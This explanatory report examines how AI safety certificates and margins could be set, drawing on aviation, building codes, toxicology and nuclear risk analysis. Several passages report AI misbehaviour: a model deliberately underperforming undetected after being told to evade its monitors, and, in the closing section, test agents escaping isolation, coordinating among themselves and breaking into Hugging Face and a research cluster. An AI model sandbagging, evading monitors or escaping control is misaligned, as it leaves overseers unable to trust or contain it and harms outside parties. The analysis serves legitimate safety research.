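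The researchers give each model several versions of every item. They reword the request, change its tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in a simulated job, with instructions, documents and some pressure to finish the task. The original wording doesn't count toward the score, because models may have seen it in training. Users of the index can choose either an average over the altered versions or a worst-case score, which uses only the lowest result for each item.

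| Model | Average | Worst-case score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

All 18 models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when each item was scored by its worst version. A certifier who used the average would rate Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash as almost equally safe, but Llama's worst-case score is 13 points lower.

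Some of the drop from the average score to the worst-case score is statistical, because the lowest of several varying results is always below their average. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of five versions of an item safely, it would get all five right on only 59% of items. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages about 90 but has a worst-case score of 73, which is higher than 59 and suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain items. Running the same wording five times would show how much of the drop comes from chance and how much from the changes in wording.

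Some rewrites also changed what the item tested. A human reviewer compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the same harm. The share was 96% for loss of control but only 67% for manipulation, so the worst-case scores for manipulation are less reliable. The automated graders agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but this check covered only 15 answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and 5 about loss of control.

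An average score is reasonable if users are not trying to defeat the safeguards and the test reflects the mix of wordings they use. A worst-case score is more relevant when someone will keep rephrasing a request until one version works. Persistent attackers are a greater concern with weapons than with defamation, which is a reason to use different rules for different hazards.

### Volume of use and repeated attempts

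A rate that looks small in a test can produce many failures in use. If a system has violation rate p and receives N requests like those in the test, the expected number of violations is Np, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a system produces no violations on n test prompts, testers can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 3/n, and a rate of 3/n would mean three violations in the next n requests. Testing therefore gives strong assurance only for an amount of use much smaller than the test itself. For 12,000 prompts with no violations, the upper bound is 0.025%. At that rate, a system that received 10 million similar requests a year would give 2,500 unsafe answers. To be 95% confident of no more than one expected violation a year at that volume, testers would need about 30 million prompts with no violations.

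The same formula applies, less reliably, to one person who tries repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in 100 attempts and about 63% in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. A system may refuse one request however often someone repeats it, but comply with a different request every time. People also learn from failed attempts, which can make later ones more likely to succeed than the formula implies.

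A limit should specify what it counts. For defamation, a violation rate per answer may be appropriate, because each false statement does separate damage. For weapons, one success may be enough for someone to cause harm, so the more relevant figure is the chance that a determined person succeeds before the developer stops them. Blocking accounts after suspicious requests would reduce that chance without changing the violation rate per answer.

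### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure for certifying an upper bound on an AI system's failure rate. They were motivated partly by research in which small formatting changes switched language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and defines the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must stay within that limit. The range might cover variations in phrasing for a chatbot, or glare and dirt for a camera. Levy and Perl insist that the authority publish both before testing begins, because they consider the acceptable failure rate a value judgement that engineers cannot derive from data.

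In the second stage, the developer measures the system with two existing methods, called RoMA and gRoMA. Neither requires access to the system's internal workings. For a system that classifies images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a category, such as "pedestrian detected", and draw a random set of images that the system classifies correctly.
2. Make many small random changes to each image, within the agreed range.
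3. For each altered image, record the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
4. Check whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and apply a mathematical transformation if they do not.
5. Use the bell curve to estimate how often a random change would cause a wrong answer.
6. Average these estimates over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound.

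The system passes if the result is no higher than δ. A developer that changes the system has to repeat the second stage.

The proposal can accommodate both separate limits and an overall limit. In an example about automatic braking, Levy and Perl divide the total permitted risk among camera glare, a damaged lens and electronic noise. They weight each by how often it occurs:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

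Each P is the chance of failure under one condition, and each ω is how often the system meets that condition. An authority could set a separate limit for each P so that their sum, weighted by ω, stays within the overall limit δ.

Levy and Perl's braking example takes its overall limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, but they provide no measurements. They say a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but don't give the result. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would make certification impossible in practice. Even a margin of 0.1% at 95% confidence would require about 1.5 million images, compared with about 3,000 for a simple test that finds no failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems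 that are safe enough.

Their limit is also a rate per hour, while the procedure estimates a rate per altered image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how often an error in one image would stop the car from braking.

The normality assumption is another weak point. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A thousand samples can show that a distribution looks normal near its centre, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it remains normal that far out. Levy and Perl recognise that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

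In reported tests, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% on small neural networks of about 300 neurons. For a language model with random typing errors, the confidence values often failed the normality check, so the formal guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still close. In one case, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of typing errors left the answer unchanged, while the exact figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small when about 5% of changes cause a failure, but it is larger than a failure limit of 0.1%.

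The procedure also starts only with images that the system classifies correctly. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians in perfect conditions, those errors don't enter the calculation. The certificate would cover how well correct answers withstand small disturbances, so the authority would need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks from the certificate. RoMA treats failures as random events, like faults in an aircraft component. The certificate also doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range, so Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that would switch a vehicle to a safe fallback if, for example, the weather became worse than in the tests. These exclusions are reasonable for a braking camera, because glare and dirt aren't deliberate attempts to make it fail. But the exclusions leave out most of the danger in hazard categories such as weapons and cyber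 attack, where the people of greatest concern choose their requests to make the system fail.

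## How limits and margins are set

Levy and Perl took their limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation. Aircraft regulators reached that figure by setting an overall target for accidents and dividing it among separate hazards. An AI regulator might hope to copy this method.

### From an accident rate to one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the method to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards from aircraft system design caused a tenth of them. It concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

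To check a design against that target, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities. The authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical. In its later rules it therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults leads to them. It gave each condition an equal share of the target:

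1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The aviation training company Sassofia (2024) gives the same derivation and calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, gives a different account, starting from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Systems would have caused a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, so the target of one per 10 million would have required a fourfold improvement. In the FAA's account, the target only held new designs to the existing rate. The FAA's account is better documented because it traces the figures to the Concorde standard. But its starting figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and both accounts arrive at the same limit.

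The limit depends heavily on the number of conditions. If an aircraft had 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe three times per 10 million hours. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, so 100 conditions could reach the same total while each complied.

If all the aircraft of one type fly 60 million hours in total, a failure condition at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average. This fits the FAA's description of a catastrophic failure condition as one that nobody expects to see in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would together cause six catastrophes on average.

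Real aircraft do much better than this, because most conditions are well below the limit or don't exist. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of flying are therefore better evidence for the limit than its derivation.

### Limits by severity

Less severe failures have looser limits.

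| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
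| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor conditions. Above that level, each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. This keeps expected harm roughly the same across levels. A hazardous condition that killed one person and occurred as often as its limit allows would cause one death per 10 million hours, and so would a catastrophic condition that killed 100. But the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 300.

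The classes imply how much worse one severity is than another, but manufacturers can't use this to offset one risk against another. For example, a very reliable navigation system doesn't entitle an aircraft to less reliable flight controls. An AI regulator could likewise group hazards into classes by the harm they can do and set one limit for each class. It would then have to judge how severe each hazard is, but it wouldn't have to decide how much extra protection against fraud makes up for more help with weapons.

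A catastrophic condition must have a low probability, and no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure is. There are narrow exceptions for physically implausible events and extremely rare operating conditions. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, if the same burst tyre would destroy two hydraulic pumps, losing both counts as a single failure.

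This rule is easier to apply to AI than the one-in-a-billion limit because it doesn't require estimating a probability. If one jailbreak defeats a model's refusals for weapons, fraud and self-harm, those refusals have a common cause of failure. For the most serious hazards, a certifier who followed the aviation rule would require another safeguard that the same jailbreak would not defeat. A separate monitoring system might qualify, but a second copy of the same model probably would not.

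### Average risk and the risk of a particular flight

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to the average over all flights of an aircraft type. An average can hide dangerous flights, just as a pooled score can hide a dangerous hazard category.

Suppose that a catastrophe requires a backup part and a main part to fail. The backup's failure triggers no warning, so on 1 flight in 1,000 the aircraft takes off with a broken backup. The main part fails once per million hours. The average rate is then

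1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The design meets the limit, but the passengers on that flight face 1,000 times the average risk, and one more failure would cause a disaster. Regulators call the risk on a particular flight its "specific risk."

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that now limits it, explains that earlier US regulations did not stop the FAA from certifying such an aircraft. Hidden failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. European regulators acted sooner, proposing criteria in EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* (2014) and adopting them in January 2020.

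The US rule covers catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that it cannot practically remove the problem, for instance by adding a warning or another backup. The design must then meet all of these limits:

- The average probability of the catastrophe is about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less.
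- The probability that the hidden failure is present is 1 in 1,000 or less.
- Once the hidden failure is present, the probability of the failure that would complete the catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.

A design that barely met the last two limits would have an average probability of 1 in 100 million, ten times too high, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of them.

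A design can also meet the limit on average probability and still be rejected. In an FAA example with two parts, one fails four times per million hours and can stay broken unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed reaches 4 in 1,000. The other fails once per 10 million hours. The average probability of losing both is about 4 in 10 billion per hour, well within the limit, but the design is rejected because the first part is too likely to have failed unnoticed.

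AI safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a determined user gets past a model's refusals on 1 attempt in 100, and that a monitor stops all of these attempts except on the 1 day in 1,000 when it is down. On average, 1 attempt in 100,000 succeeds, but during the outage 1 in 100 does. An attacker who learned of the outage could also save all their attempts for that day, whereas a hydraulic failure is no more likely when the backup is broken.

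A certifier could deal with this by copying the structure of the aviation rule. The certifier would limit how long each safeguard can be out of action unnoticed, and test the system with that safeguard switched off. Neither requirement would follow from a limit on the average violation rate.

### What the aviation figures leave out

The FAA's probabilities cover only hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that break or wear out, and not mistakes in design and software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex, integrated system, so manufacturers rely on "development assurance" to catch such mistakes. This is a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and how engineers carry it out. The checks are more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

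The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews and maintenance staff. Its analysis of outside events, such as bird strikes and lightning, leaves out sabotage. It also exempts some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. For that equipment, it requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

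Most of the failures that worry AI regulators belong to these excluded groups. A language model gives a dangerous answer because of what it learned in training, not because a part has worn out. People who ask for help with weapons are closer to saboteurs than to bird strikes. A one-in-a-billion limit for AI would therefore apply aviation's method to kinds of failure that aviation regulators chose to exclude from it. Their rules for software and evacuation equipment are a better precedent. These rules require specified safeguards and become stricter as the possible harm grows, which is similar to how capability thresholds work.

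A regulator could still try to derive AI limits from an overall target. Suppose it accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that AI would cause a catastrophe, and divided this equally among ten developers and four hazards. Each developer would have a limit of 1 in 40,000 per year for each hazard, but nobody can show that a model meets it. The British authority began with an observed accident rate and an estimate of how many accidents systems had caused. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and researchers cannot convert a score on a virology test into an annual probability.

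The unit would also matter. Aviation limits apply per flight hour, so the number of accidents they allow rises with the amount of flying. A yearly limit shared by all AI developers would not rise with use, but each new developer would reduce the others' shares.

For more frequent harms, such as fraud or defamation, a regulator could eventually collect enough cases to estimate a rate and set a target below it. The aviation method will therefore probably become usable first for the hazards where an occasional failure matters least.

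### Separate safety factors in structural design

Structural engineers face a question closer to that of how large a margin should be. Under the older method in the United States, allowable stress design, an engineer added up the expected loads on a beam and applied one overall safety factor, typically 1.67 for bending in steel. In 1986, the American Institute of Steel Construction introduced an alternative with a separate factor for each kind of load and another for the strength of the steel. For a floor beam, the main requirement is now

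1.2D + 1.6L ≤ 0.9R

D is the dead load, which is the weight of the building itself. L is the live load, such as people and furniture, and R is the beam's nominal strength. If x is the ratio of live to dead load, the effective overall factor is

R / (D + L) = (1.2 + 1.6x) / (0.9(1 + x))

The following figures are for beams that all carry a total of 200 kilonewtons, about the weight of 20 tonnes.

| Live-to-dead ratio | Dead load (kN) | Live load (kN) | Strength required (kN) | Effective overall factor |
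|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 311 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 333 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 33 | 167 | 341 | 1.70 |

The older rule would require a strength of 334 kilonewtons in every case. Under the newer rule, a beam that mainly supports people and furniture must be about 2% stronger than that, while a beam with equal dead and live loads can be 7% weaker.

Live loads get a larger factor than dead loads because they are harder to predict, whereas a single factor applies the same margin to both. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete slab from the drawings, and actual dead loads typically vary by about 10%. The heaviest live load in a building's lifetime varies by about 25%, since an office may become an archive full of paper.

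To calibrate the factors, researchers used a reliability index, β, which measures how far a structure is from failure relative to the uncertainty. In a simple version,

β = ln(average strength / average load) / √(V² + U²)

where V and U are the relative variations in strength and load. Suppose that the average strength is 1.8 times the average load, strength varies by 12% and load by 16%. Then β is 0.588/0.2, or about 2.9, which corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 1 in 600 if both quantities follow the usual lognormal distribution. If load varied by only 9%, an average strength of 1.55 times the load would give the same β. The more predictable load needs a smaller margin for the same safety.

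A team led by Bruce Ellingwood at the US National Bureau of Standards published the main calibration in 1980. The researchers calculated β for structures that met the existing codes and chose targets close to those values. The targets were about 3 for dead and live loads together and lower for combinations with wind or earthquakes. The researchers then looked for factors that came near those targets over a wide range of structures. The steel institute matched its new rule to the old one at a live-to-dead load ratio of 3, which is why the table gives 1.67 at that ratio.

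The statistics thus determined how the margin was divided among the loads, while the overall level of safety came from existing practice. That was defensible because buildings designed to the older codes had performed well for decades. MLCommons also bases its grades on existing systems, but none of them has a safety record that long.

### Separate margins for AI hazards

The steel method suggests that an AI certifier should set a larger margin where the measurement is less reliable. FAR.AI found that its automated graders missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a grader misses a fraction *a* of unsafe answers, and false alarms are ignored, multiplying the measured rate by 1/(1 − *a*) corrects for the misses. This gives a margin factor of 1.49 for biology and 1.13 for cybersecurity. With a limit of 1%, the highest acceptable measured rates would be 0.67%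 for biology and 0.89% for cybersecurity. A common factor of 1.3 would be too lax for biology and stricter than necessary for cybersecurity.

Other errors would need their own factors, and some are much larger. When Yang and colleagues disguised the risk in their queries, every model they tested gave unsafe answers at least 3.5 times as often as it did to plain queries. A margin factor of 2 would be too small to cover that increase if the certifier had tested only plain queries.

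The comparison with buildings is limited because the loads on a building don't respond to its design, whereas attackers search for an AI system's weakest points and share what they find. A safety factor that was large enough for last year's jailbreaks may be too small for this year's, so an AI certifier would have to recalibrate far more often than a building-code committee does.

### Margins that developers have stated

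Developers' margins for dangerous capabilities have mostly concerned timing, because a model improves during training and could cross a threshold between tests.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined its safety margin in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for tests that would give warning while the model still needed six times more to reach the level of concern. Because effective compute could grow almost fourfold between tests, this left a factor of about 6/4, or 1.5, to cover all other errors.

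Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer when it revised the policy in October 2024. A fourfold increase still triggered a full assessment, and so did six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Staff were now to forecast informally whether further progress would change the results before the next round of tests. These forecasts could use more information than the fixed buffer, but outsiders could check the buffer more easily, although Anthropic had not shown that a factor of six was enough. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again.

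Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, took a similar approach. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned "early warning" tests with alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels, but not the level itself. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. The alert gave the company time to act, as intended, but the framework did not specify how far below the critical level an alert threshold should be, so outsiders could not judge how much time the company had.

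The EU's Code of Practice turns the margin into a commitment for the companies that sign it. Samwald and colleagues list the limitations, changes and uncertainties that it must take into account:

- the sources of the risk, for example because a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate
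- the safeguards, which people may get around, switch off or subvert

The list resembles the separate factors for load and strength in a building code, but has no numbers. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so two companies could choose very different margins for the same hazard. But each company must describe its margins in the report it sends to the AI Office before release. The AI Office could compare these reports to learn which margins companies use and how they justify them, which a regulator would need to know before setting a minimum.

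The Code comes closest to calibration when it refers to the accuracy of past assessments. A developer could record what its tests implied about each model at release, then compare this with what users had managed to do with the model a year later. After enough models, the developer could use the differences to estimate how large the margin should have been.

### The margin in an inability argument

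A developer can argue that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the steps of this "inability argument" and the role of the margin in it:

1. A red team works out how people, or the system itself, could cause the catastrophe if there were no restrictions.
2. The team designs safer "proxy tasks" that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do, such as answering questions about the development of biological weapons.
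3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it on examples of people doing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the certificate lasts, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies compared with the people who might use the system for harm.

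Each step can fail. The examples may be too few, or the system may be able to do the task by a method they don't show. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the fine-tuning. The red team will probably miss the best scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan, use tools or check its work. Success on a task proves that the system has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did something wrong.

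The margin compensates for some of these weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose testing easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring the gap between the hardest version the system can do and the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous task is to carry out a cyber attack on a real company without help. A system that cannot find a known flaw in a short program is far from being able to do this, but one that can break into a simplified copy of the company's network might need only a modest improvement in scaffolding.

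This makes the argument much stronger for weak systems. The researchers' example is GPT-2, a 2019 model that was far too limited to cause a catastrophe. They consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as systems become more capable. These arguments already no longer work for GPT-6 Astra in biology, where OpenAI rates it High, or in cybersecurity, where OpenAI rates it Critical. Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer cannot claim a margin below it and has to argue instead that its safeguards are sufficient. The margin then has to cover errors in the tests of those safeguards.

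The length of the certificate also affects the margin. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a fixed "deployment window", after which regulators would reassess the system. A three-month certificate needs to allow for fewer new jailbreaks and scaffolding methods than a three-year one. A certifier could offer developers a choice between a large margin and frequent retesting, provided the certifier could withdraw the system between tests. Withdrawal is impossible once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, so open models need margins that cover improvements for as long as people might use them.

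### How large the errors are

Researchers and developers have measured parts of these errors, but not enough to calibrate a margin.

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra give some idea of how large under-elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's full ability, can be. Counting refusals as correct answers raised its scores on the four tests for High by 4 to 27 percentage points. These are upper estimates of the effect of refusals, because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. They don't include any ability that the model failed to show for other reasons. They suggest that a single margin would not suit all four tests, even though the tests cover the same domain. A margin of 10 points would have been more than enough for two of them and too small for the other two.

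Improvements made after training can exceed the buffers developers have stated. In a 2023 survey of such techniques, including better prompting, tools and scaffolding, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Anthropic's 2023 buffer left room for a gain of only about 1.5-fold if a model had grown fourfold since its last test. The comparison is rough, because gains on a benchmark may not translate into dangerous abilities and Anthropic's tests already used some of these techniques. Developers have also built many of them into current models, so the same methods would add less today, though nobody knows how much new ones will add.

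Margins are hardest to set for models that recognise when they are being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried statistical checks, but without an earlier result for comparison, these missed most runs in which a model was cautious in every category. Even a check with a good detection rate would not show how far a test result was from the truth, which a certifier would need to know to set a margin.

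A larger margin may not help at all if a model deliberately does badly on a test. Margins suit errors with some practical bound, such as a floor load that varies by a quarter or a grader that misses a third of unsafe answers. A model that underperforms on purpose could get almost any score below its true ability, including one that satisfies the largest margin a certifier might demand. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it underperformed without being detected. To rule out deliberate underperformance, a certifier would need other evidence, such as signs in the model's internal activity that it was trying to do its best.

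## Risks that separate certificates miss

A margin protects against errors in the result for one hazard. Even if every result is right and every hazard is within its limit, the total risk may still be too high. Two abilities that are tolerable separately may also be dangerous together, and some harms may not fit any category.

### Accepted risks that add up

As with the hospital robot's 20 hazards, risks that are acceptable one by one can add up. If a certifier accepts a 1% chance per year of a serious event from each of 12 independent hazards, the chance of at least one such event in a year is

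1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

The 1% here is the chance that a given hazard strikes in the real world in a given year, not a violation rate on a test. The chance that at least one of the 12 hazards strikes in a year could be anywhere from 1%, if they always strike together, to 12%, if no two ever strike in the same year.

Risks also add up across systems. If ten developers each had a system like this, and all the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one serious event somewhere would be about 70% a year. An overall limit for each system would lower this figure but not cap it, because the total also depends on how many systems people use.

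### Chemical mixtures

Toxicologists have the same problem, because people take in many chemicals at once while most limits apply to one chemical at a time. One solution is the hazard index, which the US Environmental Protection Agency included in its 1986 guidelines on mixtures:

HI = E₁/L₁ + … + Eₖ/Lₖ

Each E is a person's exposure to one chemical, and each L is the limit for that chemical. An index above 1 is a warning, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

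US workplace rules use the same sum for mixtures of air contaminants. In the regulation's example, workers breathe three substances at 500, 45 and 40 parts per million, with limits of 1,000, 200 and 200. The sum is 0.925, so the mixture is acceptable. If the first concentration rose to 600, the sum would be 1.025 and the mixture would break the rule, even though each substance would still be within its limit.

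Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested whether chemicals can act together when each is too dilute to have a detectable effect. They used yeast cells with a human oestrogen receptor, which produce a measurable signal when a chemical activates the receptor. They measured the response to each of eight weakly oestrogenic chemicals, including bisphenol A, then mixed the chemicals in amounts adjusted for potency so that none would dominate. The mixture had a substantial effect even though each chemical was below both its "no observed effect" concentration and the concentration estimated to produce 1% of the maximum effect.

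The researchers compared several ways of predicting that effect. Independent action, which combines the separate effects with the formula used for the 12 hazards above, clearly underestimated it. Eight independent effects of less than 1% can combine to at most 7.7%. Concentration addition, which treats the chemicals as interchangeable doses of one substance, predicted the results accurately.

These methods can give very different predictions. Suppose eight chemicals are each present at half the concentration that produces a 1% effect, and each chemical's effect grows with the square of its concentration. Each one alone would have an effect of 0.25%. Independent action predicts a combined effect of about 2%. Concentration addition treats the mixture as one chemical at four times the concentration that produces a 1% effect, so it predicts 16%.

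The experiment used yeast and chemicals that act on the same receptor, so it doesn't show that every mixture is dangerous. In 2011, three scientific committees that advise the European Commission found no robust evidence that mixtures of chemicals that act in different ways are a concern if each chemical is at or below its no-effect level. They recommended assuming concentration addition when nobody knows how the chemicals act.

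In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission said it would assess how to add a "mixture assessment factor" to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The factor would tighten the limit for each chemical to allow for exposure to the others. If the factor were 10, ten chemicals at their new limits would have a hazard index of 1. The Commission planned to propose the revision of REACH in 2022, but has repeatedly postponed it.

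A certifier could calculate a similar index for AI by dividing each violation rate by its limit and adding the results. In the earlier example with a 1% limit in six categories, system A would have an index of 4.0 and system B 4.8. But an index of 1 has no special meaning for hazards as different as defamation and weapons. Toxicologists refine the index by including only chemicals that affect the same organ or act in the same way. The closest equivalent in AI may be hazards that affect the same person, as when a vulnerable user gets slightly bad medical advice and slight encouragement to self-harm.

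### Adding up nuclear risks

Nuclear safety analysts add up risks with very different causes. They estimate how often internal faults (such as a broken pipe), fires, floods and earthquakes would each damage a reactor's core. For each cause, they multiply the frequency of the initial event by the chance that the plant's safety systems then fail. For earthquakes, they repeat this for each strength of shaking and add the results. Every estimate is in the same unit, core damage events per reactor-year, so the estimates can be added. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one event in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for the total.

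The NRC nevertheless warns against simply adding the estimates and comparing the total with a benchmark. NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in these analyses, explains that some estimates are more detailed and realistic than others. For instance, analysts often make cautious assumptions about fires because a realistic analysis is difficult. The following figures are invented.

| Cause | Core damage events per million reactor-years, with cautious fire analysis | With realistic fire analysis |
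|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 10 | 10 |
| Internal flooding | 2 | 2 |
| Fire | 40 | 10 |
| Earthquake | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

In the cautious analysis, fire makes up two-thirds of the total, so the plant's owner would probably spend most on fire protection. In the realistic analysis, fire is no worse than internal faults and only slightly worse than earthquakes.

Adding risk estimates can also cause errors when some are more uncertain than others. Suppose an estimate of earthquake risk follows a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. Its mean is then about 2.7 times its median, so adding medians would understate the total. Adding 95th percentiles would usually overstate it, because the risks are unlikely to all be that high at once. The NRC therefore wants decision-makers to look at the separate contributions and the assumptions behind them as well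 as the total.

AI test results differ in similar ways. OpenAI took a cautious view of mixed evidence when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so that rating may be too high. FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of successful jailbreaks in biology, so an estimate based on their results is probably too low. Nobody could interpret the sum of the two. AI testers also have no common unit for their results, unlike nuclear analysts.

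Adding up separate risk estimates can also miss interactions between causes. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Analysts who studied flooding and the loss of grid power separately could have underestimated the risk of both at once.

### Harms that take two abilities

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list Fukushima among accidents that arose at least partly from unexpected interactions. They write that complex systems often fail this way even when every component meets its own requirements. Engineers may also draw the system's boundary too narrowly, so they study a machine and its operators but not the organisation around them.

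An AI system's abilities can interact too. Suppose a fraud requires a model to persuade an employee and break into an account, two steps that succeed independently, and a certifier limits each ability to a 60% success rate. Model X succeeds 50% of the time at each step, so it passes both tests and can complete the fraud 25% of the time. Model Y succeeds 90% of the time at persuasion and 10% at breaking in, so it fails the persuasion test, although it can complete the fraud only 9% of the time. A single score that averaged the two abilities would rate both models at 50%.

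### Harms in the wrong category or none

AILuminate counts each unsafe response under its prompt's category, so some harms end up in the wrong category and others in only one of the two where they belong. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a response that endorses violent crime against people of a certain race, which belongs under both hate and violent crime. Human annotators only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one.

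Separate certificates can hide many failures of the same kind if violations are counted by the category of the prompt rather than the hazard in the response. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. It helps with violent crime in 8 responses to violent-crime prompts and in 5 responses in each of the other 11 categories, with no other violations. The measured rates are 0.8% for violent crime and 0.5% for every other category, so the system meets a 1% limit in all of them. But it has helped with violent crime 63 times, nearly eight times as often as the violent-crime result suggests. The pooled rate of about 0.5% would not reveal this either. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that later versions of their benchmark could identify the hazard in each response.

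The benchmark also omits bias and environmental impact, and it doesn't check whether medical, legal or financial advice is correct. Under its rules, wrong advice about a drug can be acceptable if the response includes a disclaimer. Its single-prompt tests can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation or across many separate ones.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, and no list of hazards can be complete. A reader of a certificate may still assume that the system doesn't cause harms outside the listed categories.

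### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the test got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

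Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

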